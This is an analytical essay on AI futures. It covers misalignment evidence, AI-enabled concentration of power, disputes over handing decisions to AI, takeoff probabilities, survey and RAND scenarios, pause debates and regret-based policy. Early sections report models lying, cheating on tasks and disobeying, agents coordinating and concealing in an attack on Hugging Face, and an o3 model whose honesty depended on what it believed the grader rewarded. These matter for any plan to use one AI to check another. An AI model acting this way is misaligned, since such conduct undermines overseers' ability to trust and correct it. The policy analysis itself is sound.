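Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much it matters that most current models seem fairly nice. Patel, who hosted their November discussion, calls this question important for predicting how AI systems will treat people once they far exceed humanity in numbers and ability. Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AI will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, so today's good behaviour doesn't reassure him much. Erdil is less alarmed, though he says they differ most on how fast AI will improve.

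In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that current models offer some comfort. He accepts that they lie, cheat and disobey instructions, but argues that their failures are related to the task. A model asked to repair a program may follow the request literally and ignore its purpose, or break obvious rules to finish the job. It doesn't generally pretend to repair the program while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own.

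Barak calls this "bounded misalignment". While it lasts, developers can use one AI to check another, because the two won't secretly work together. He doesn't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme, but he notes that current ones can already carry out long plans. When an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, even the summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long.

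The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence for this view. AIs that coordinate and conceal things as these agents did would be an unreliable check on other AIs, but the cheating on tasks in the same series of incidents is the kind of failure Barak expects.

The o3 experiment is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on good behaviour. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An observer who saw only those runs would have called it trustworthy. Nobody knows how such a model would behave if it were too powerful for any grader to affect.

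Barak thinks the trend in misalignment matters more than its present level. When AI helps to build its successors, he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed the same. If it fell by 20% with each generation, about a tenth would remain after ten generations. If it rose by 20% each time, it would be about six times as high. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink without new discoveries, provided they invest enough in doing so.

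### Whom an obedient AI would serve

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reports this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others, which requires only that AI work as its owners intend.

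Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. If a government tells its tax officials to target its opponents, some officials may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Barak warns that AI systems doing the same work would do none of these things. The government could then order abuses it would not have risked with human staff.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks who will control the people who control AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he warns that with AI, the powerful could stop depending on other people as workers and soldiers. The powerful would then have less reason to pay for public education or to support a basic income for people who lose their jobs. Unlike gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone intending it, this outcome would involve people deliberately using their new power.

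Carvalho also suggests that leading AI companies could punish a country or a rival firm by cutting off its access to AI. He calls the whole scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. The danger of a cut-off depends on how easily competitors can catch up. A country that could switch to an open-weight model a few months behind the best would suffer much less. But competition among AI companies wouldn't restore the bargaining power of workers whose labor is no longer needed.

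Barak doubts that a democracy would tolerate extreme inequality, because most voters would demand that the government act. He fears more that the democracy won't survive. The laws that limit government power don't account for AI that can watch everybody or automatically make important decisions about millions of people. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. If only a few people can use the most advanced models, they may gain a large political advantage over everyone else.

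AI could be designed to refuse to take part in a power grab. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its AI to have, includes a section on avoiding harmful concentrations of power. Barak agrees with the aim but expects this safeguard to fail if it is the only one. An AI inside a classified system may not know enough to recognise a power grab, unlike a human official, who can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news. Armed forces also need predictable systems, so they will press companies for versions that refuse less. Barak adds that it would be undemocratic for a company to build an AI that decides for itself when to leak state secrets, as Edward Snowden did.

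He would rather give strong AI to the people who oversee the government, including courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI auditor can read every document in an archive, so officials couldn't hide wrongdoing by burying it in paperwork. Because people can erase its memory afterwards, they could also show it secrets they wouldn't show a human auditor.

But somebody still has to act on what the auditor finds. A president who controls the courts can ignore even a perfect audit, whereas an AI's refusal to carry out an order stops the work immediately. But an AI that can refuse a corrupt order may also refuse a legitimate one, which brings back the problem of control. Refusing to do something is less dangerous than acting to prevent it. An AI could decline to select the president's opponents for audit without leaking anything or resisting officials who want to correct it or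 switch it off. Officials could then replace it with a more obedient system, so this protection would work only if the law or the AI companies prevented that.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies disagreed publicly about whether people should ever give superintelligent AI the power to make decisions for them. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do this and, in many cases, should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

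Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Yampolskiy's example illustrates this distinction. A car that steers and brakes by itself makes life-critical decisions, but its passenger has chosen the destination and can change it. The car that goes to the gym has also chosen the destination itself. Many real tasks are harder to classify. An AI that allocates hospital beds is completing a task, but the task requires a judgment about which patients should come first. If AI did thousands of jobs like that, it would be doing much of the work of government without anyone having voted to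 put it in charge.

Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, especially if some AI systems turn out to be conscious. He objects to AI taking power that people never chose to give it. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total well-being, imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it. Some people may hold that view, but a person can think AI should make more decisions without holding it, like a patient who would rather have an AI than a tired doctor read an X-ray.

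A promise to keep humans in charge also leaves open which humans. Amodei's reference to democratic processes is more specific, but people outside a country have no vote in its democracy.

### What tests could settle

Developers could repeat the o3 experiment on every new model, before and after safety training. If the difference between the two copies shrank from one generation to the next, Barak's optimism would have much better support. If it kept growing, high scores on other safety tests would be weaker evidence of safety. Companies could also follow Google in reporting how often models take shortcuts without mentioning them.

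Tests are much worse at ruling out rare failures than common ones. A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, developers would need about three million realistic tests. They also can't safely recreate the most important situation, in which an AI really could take over.

Experiments can't show whether Yampolskiy is right either. A new control method might work even if every earlier one has failed, and a system that has behaved well for years might still fail in a situation it hasn't encountered.

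Some questions about who directs AI are testable too. A government could plant evidence of an improper order in an agency's records, then see whether auditors with AI find it more often than auditors without. The result would show whether Barak's auditors can detect abuse, but not whether a court would stop it. Even if the tax office's AI obeyed perfectly, voters and legislators would have to decide who should be allowed to give it orders, because engineers can't determine that by experiment.

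## How the three answers depend on each other, and what follows for policy

Suppose a minister puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 50%. If takeoff is fast, the minister sees a 70% chance of a unipolar outcome, because the leader may finish before anybody catches up. If it is slow, the chance is only 10%. With these made-up numbers, the possible futures divide like this:

| | One agent holds decisive power | Several agents share power | Total |
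|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Slow takeoff | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The probability of a fast takeoff with one winner is 35%. Multiplying the overall probabilities of the two outcomes would give only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, because that calculation treats them as independent.

Including the question of control makes the error larger. Say people lose control of AI in 50% of the fast futures with one winner, 40% of the fast futures with several, 20% of the slow futures with one winner and 10% of the slow futures with several. The overall chance of losing control is then 29%. Multiplying the overall chances of a fast takeoff, a single winner and a loss of control gives about 6% for all three happening together. The correct figure is 17.5%, about three times as high.

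### How each answer changes the others

A fast takeoff favours a single winner and gives safety researchers less time to find problems in one generation of AI before the next arrives.

The influence runs the other way too. In RAND's exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage responded more aggressively. A government that expects a single winner may therefore race and help cause the fast takeoff it fears. A developer that is far ahead has time to stop and fix a problem, but one with a rival two weeks behind may not dare to. Better control could also speed up progress, because companies would trust AI with more of their research.

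Slower progress gives safety researchers more time, but it also lets more developers catch up. Suppose a developer that built superintelligence today would have a 10% chance of losing control of it. Five more years of research cut that chance to 3%, but by then ten developers can build it. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

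Although each developer has become safer, the world has become more dangerous. To keep the total risk at 10%, research would have to cut each developer's risk to about 1%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since the first developers to succeed might help defend everyone against a later failure. But it is still a good reason to combine any slowdown with limits on who can get large numbers of chips.

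Agreements are also harder to keep when there are more developers. If each has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 81% with two developers and 35% with ten.

Shared danger can make restraint more attractive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game and finds that risks such as misalignment and misuse could create conditions for cooperation. A simple example shows how. Two countries each choose whether to race. Racing alone is worth 10, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each, mutual racing is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose that any racing brings a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost both countries 50, for an expected loss of 10. One country's payoffs become:

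| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −10 |
| Race | 0 | −8 |

Holding back is now the better choice if the other country does the same, but racing is still better if the other races. The danger makes a deal possible, but each country must believe the other will keep it, so inspections may matter as much as agreement about the risk.

### A survey that rated the answers separately

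*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used a survey to study these connections. The researchers, from the US National Intelligence University, approached AI companies' safety teams, machine-learning researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums about alignment. Respondents rated 47 possible conditions, grouped under 14 headings. The team received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood but only 42 for impact on security and stability, which many people found too speculative to judge.

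| Condition | Likelihood (out of 100) | Impact (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 45 | 88 |
| Moderate takeoff that surprises society | 55 | 60 |
| Moderate takeoff driven by competition | 55 | 50 |
| Slow takeoff | 33 | 20 |
| One small group holds advanced AI | 38 | 75 |
| Several powers hold it | 66 | 56 |
| Almost anyone can get it | 49 | 40 |
| Advanced AI within 20 years | 42 | 78 |
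| In 20 to 40 years | 66 | 59 |
| In over 40 years | 43 | 34 |

Respondents thus expected several powers to hold advanced AI but thought a fast takeoff would do the most harm. On control, they gave influence-seeking AI a likelihood score of 65 and an impact score of 84. The three scores for timing add up to 151, so the scores aren't probabilities. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so its timing scores are out of date.

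Kilian and colleagues averaged the scores of two conditions to combine them. A fast takeoff and control by one small group would together get a likelihood score of (45 + 38) ÷ 2 = 41.5. If the scores were probabilities, the chance of both happening would be at most 38%, and it would be 17% if the two conditions were independent. We can't tell from the average which of these two figures is closer to the truth.

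The team also looked for conditions with correlated scores. One group tended towards fast takeoff and centralised AI, and another towards slower takeoff and widely spread AI. This pattern fits the minister's table, but it may mean only that people who worry about one danger also worry about others. Some correlations between headings were above 0.99, which is suspiciously high for opinions on such different subjects.

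The team wrote four scenarios from these groupings. Emergence, the least likely and most harmful, has a fast takeoff before 2042 in a non-Western state during an arms race. In Balancing Act, the mildest, countries turn inward and advanced AI arrives after about 2062. The other two describe competing blocs of countries and a network of limited systems like Drexler's AI services.

The survey couldn't measure how one answer changes another, because respondents were told to rate every condition independently. It would be better to ask people how likely one developer is to end up with decisive power if takeoff lasts less than a year, and then ask the same people about a ten-year takeoff. The difference between their answers would show how much they think speed matters.

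### Eight futures for the United States and its rivals

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of developers with the effect on world politics. The RAND team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 26 experts on AI and geopolitics. They chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, and defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task people can.

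| | The United States gains power | Its adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | A coalition of democracies leads | A second cold war | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | American leadership, as in the 1990s | Chinese dominance | The AGI Coup | War |

Every outcome appears in both rows, so the number of developers doesn't determine who benefits. Equal power can also be a loss for the country that used to be ahead. In the second cold war scenario, the United States and China build roughly equivalent AGI, although each tries to deny the other resources. The team counts this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States no longer has a clear economic and military edge.

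Pavel and colleagues say that their two dimensions aren't fully independent. If training AI became much cheaper, more groups could build AGI and export controls on chips would do less to stop them. Export controls can also limit how many groups develop AGI. The hopeful future in which democracies lead also depends on allies agreeing about chips, attackers gaining no advantage over defenders, and developers being able to make AGI reliable. If they can't make it reliable, an American lead could endanger Americans.

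Timing is not a separate dimension in the scenarios, but a close race that ends in 2028 would leave much less time for an allied agreement on chips than one that ends in 2045.

Sarma and colleagues connect beliefs about timing and speed to policies. Somebody who expects AGI soon, a rapid takeoff and quick adoption will want urgent spending on safety. Somebody who expects deep learning to stall will worry more about wasting money on preparations. Somebody who expects rapid technical progress but slow economic change may prefer to wait for effects on jobs before changing labour policy. Their chapter on expert disagreement also cites RAND's *Pivots and Pathways on the Road to Artificial General Intelligence Futures*, which Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury published in October 2025.

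### One project or several, open or closed weights

Recommendations for AI policy often conflict because they assume different futures. A single national project would remove the domestic rivals that make a company afraid to pause, which would be very valuable in a fast takeoff. But it would give a few officials control of the strongest AI and might convince China that America was trying to dominate it. If takeoff were slow, the officials could keep that power for decades, while the country lost the benefits of competition between companies.

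The dispute over open-weight models has a similar structure. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* treats open weights as a way to limit the concentration of power, but one that needs strong defences against misuse. Whether defenders can keep up depends on how soon open models follow the best closed ones. If defenders need four months to fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit, a six-month gap gives them enough time, but a three-month gap doesn't. A government could therefore support open weights today and oppose them later without changing its values.

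### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to change all three answers together. In its recommended future, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and can verify each other's compliance. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. People spend the extra years working on alignment, spreading power more widely and making sure they can reverse their decisions. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

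The plan is slow only compared with the alternative. Its economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, even with strict limits on AI progress and robot production. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans have paid work. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the new wealth, so most people would depend on a government that no longer needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of dependence, even when incomes are rising.

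Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce a July interview in which Kokotajlo discussed how the two governments might reach such a deal. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that American politicians would see AI policy and rivalry with China as inseparable by 2028. The reader also thought that a government worried enough to make the deal would take over the AI companies. If so, a plan meant to spread power would first concentrate it in the government. An agreement strong enough to stop every secret project might also count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with two governments in charge.

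### The argument over a pause

In Patel's November 2026 interview, Christiano proposed a more limited pause, in which AI companies would stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. American companies would then find it very hard to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano also doubts that the companies' risk assessment and governance are good enough to notice such a problem in time.

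Critics can reply that a pause gives up the lead it is supposed to protect. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and need six months to improve their security. If they pause and Chinese companies keep working at the same pace, the lead shrinks to two months. If the Americans don't pause, a theft might eliminate it. Judged only by the expected lead, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 75%. If the lead is only three months, the same pause puts China three months ahead.

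That calculation leaves out Christiano's main point, which is that a two-month lead that is safe from theft gives a company some time to slow down later, while a larger lead that theft could erase overnight may not. Chinese developers also learn from American releases, so an American pause would probably slow them too.

Another objection is that chips would keep accumulating while researchers waited. If the world's stock doubles every year, a three-year pause in algorithm research would end with eight times as many chips, and progress could then jump. The Emergence scenario of Kilian and colleagues begins with such a surplus of computing power. A long pause could therefore turn a slow takeoff into a fast one, unless it also limited chips.

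A pause has drawbacks even if it is safe. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed restrictions can delay AI tools for defence, and that nobody can count the discoveries researchers never made. They also note that research programmes take years to mature, so it is expensive to stop and restart them whenever forecasts change.

These objections are most convincing against a long pause by one country when superintelligence is still decades away. They are much weaker against a pause of a few months with a clear condition for ending it, if Christiano is right that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. That condition would need to define "secure". For example, the pause could end once a skilled outside team with a government's resources has tried and failed to steal a model.

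### Choosing a policy without knowing the speed

A government that doesn't know how fast takeoff will be could accelerate AI development, halt it, or prepare for trouble and act when certain triggers occur. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something close to the third option. Under this strategy, the United States would become more resilient and better able to counter adversaries' military AI, without trying to win the race or restrict it.

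Suppose the three policies have the following payoffs, where higher is better. A policy's regret in a given future is how far its payoff falls below that of the best policy for that future. Halting has the highest payoff in the fast future (10), and accelerating has the highest in the slow one (20).

| Policy | Payoff if fast | Payoff if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
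| Accelerate | −100 | 20 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Halt | 10 | −20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Prepare with triggers | −20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Preparing isn't the best policy in either future, but it has the smallest maximum regret if action comes in time. If the triggers come late and preparing is worth −40 in the fast future, its maximum regret rises to 50, and halting has the smallest at 40. The two policies tie if preparing is worth −30 in that future.

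This method ignores how likely each future is. If we compare expected payoffs instead, preparing is best when the chance of a fast takeoff is between 11% and 50%. Accelerating is best below that range, and halting is best above it. If the triggers are late, the range shrinks to between about 14% and 37.5%. A minister who puts the chance at 40% should therefore prepare if the triggers will be on time, but halt if they will be late.

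A policy's regret also depends on which other policies are in the table. Suppose officials add a deal like the one in *AI 2040*, worth 40 in the fast future and 0 in the slow one. The deal has the smallest maximum regret, at 20, but adding it raises the maximum regret for preparing to 60 and leaves that for halting at 40. If China then refuses to sign and nobody removes the deal from the table, halting looks better than preparing, although neither policy's payoffs have changed. Officials should therefore compare only policies they could carry out.

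The table also assumes that the policy doesn't affect takeoff speed, which is unlikely. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, accelerating has an expected payoff of 8 and preparing 7. If accelerating raises that chance to 20%, its expected payoff falls to −4.

Each payoff is also an average over different outcomes. For example, preparing could be worth −35 in a fast future with one winner and 15 in a fast future with several. With a 70% chance of one winner, that averages −20. If better security against theft and hacking cut the chance of one winner to 40%, the average would rise to −5. A government can therefore improve its expected payoff in a fast takeoff without slowing AI down.

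### Triggers that come soon enough

A trigger is useful only if it gives more warning than the government needs to measure the change, decide what to do and do it. If officials get new measurements every three months, take two months to decide and need four to act, they may need nine months' warning.

| Possible trigger | Who can measure it | What it could be soon enough for |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes two-week software projects | Outside testers with access to new models | More monitoring, but perhaps not a response to the fastest takeoff |
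| AI does over half of AI research | Mainly the companies themselves | Limits on an intelligence explosion, if outsiders can check the figures |
| AI can help carry out a serious cyberattack or design a pathogen | Government testers with access before release | Security measures |
| Jobs or wages fall in the occupations most exposed to AI | Statistical offices | Help for workers, but not AI safety |

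Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each policy to the kind of evidence it needs. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so officials should act before companies sell it. Governments can adjust help for workers as employment changes, but they need years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance, so they must start before the jobs disappear.

The software trigger could come soon. If the 50% time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from one week in November 2026 to two weeks in about March 2027. But in April 2026 the horizon at 80% success was an eighth as long as the horizon at 50%. If that ratio holds, a trigger that requires 80% success would come three doublings later, in early 2028. A response that takes nine months would then arrive in late 2028, long after the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human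 researchers.

AI's share of research is a more direct warning sign, but it is harder to define. AI might do 70% of the working hours in a laboratory while people make nearly all the decisions about which experiments to run. A company could report a high or low share depending on whether it counted hours or decisions. Governments would need to set the definition in advance and give outside inspectors access to the records.

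If the shortest forecasts are right, waiting for any new trigger may be a mistake. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's progress. Improving security and training inspectors takes time, so governments could start on both now and use triggers only for more costly steps, such as a halt.

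If a trigger only starts a review, as Sarma and colleagues prefer, a deadline could keep the review from dragging on. For example, officials would have 30 days to decide once AI crossed the agreed threshold, and if they didn't, a temporary limit on new training runs would take effect. A false alarm would set progress back a few weeks, but officials could no longer delay action just by continuing to argue about the evidence.
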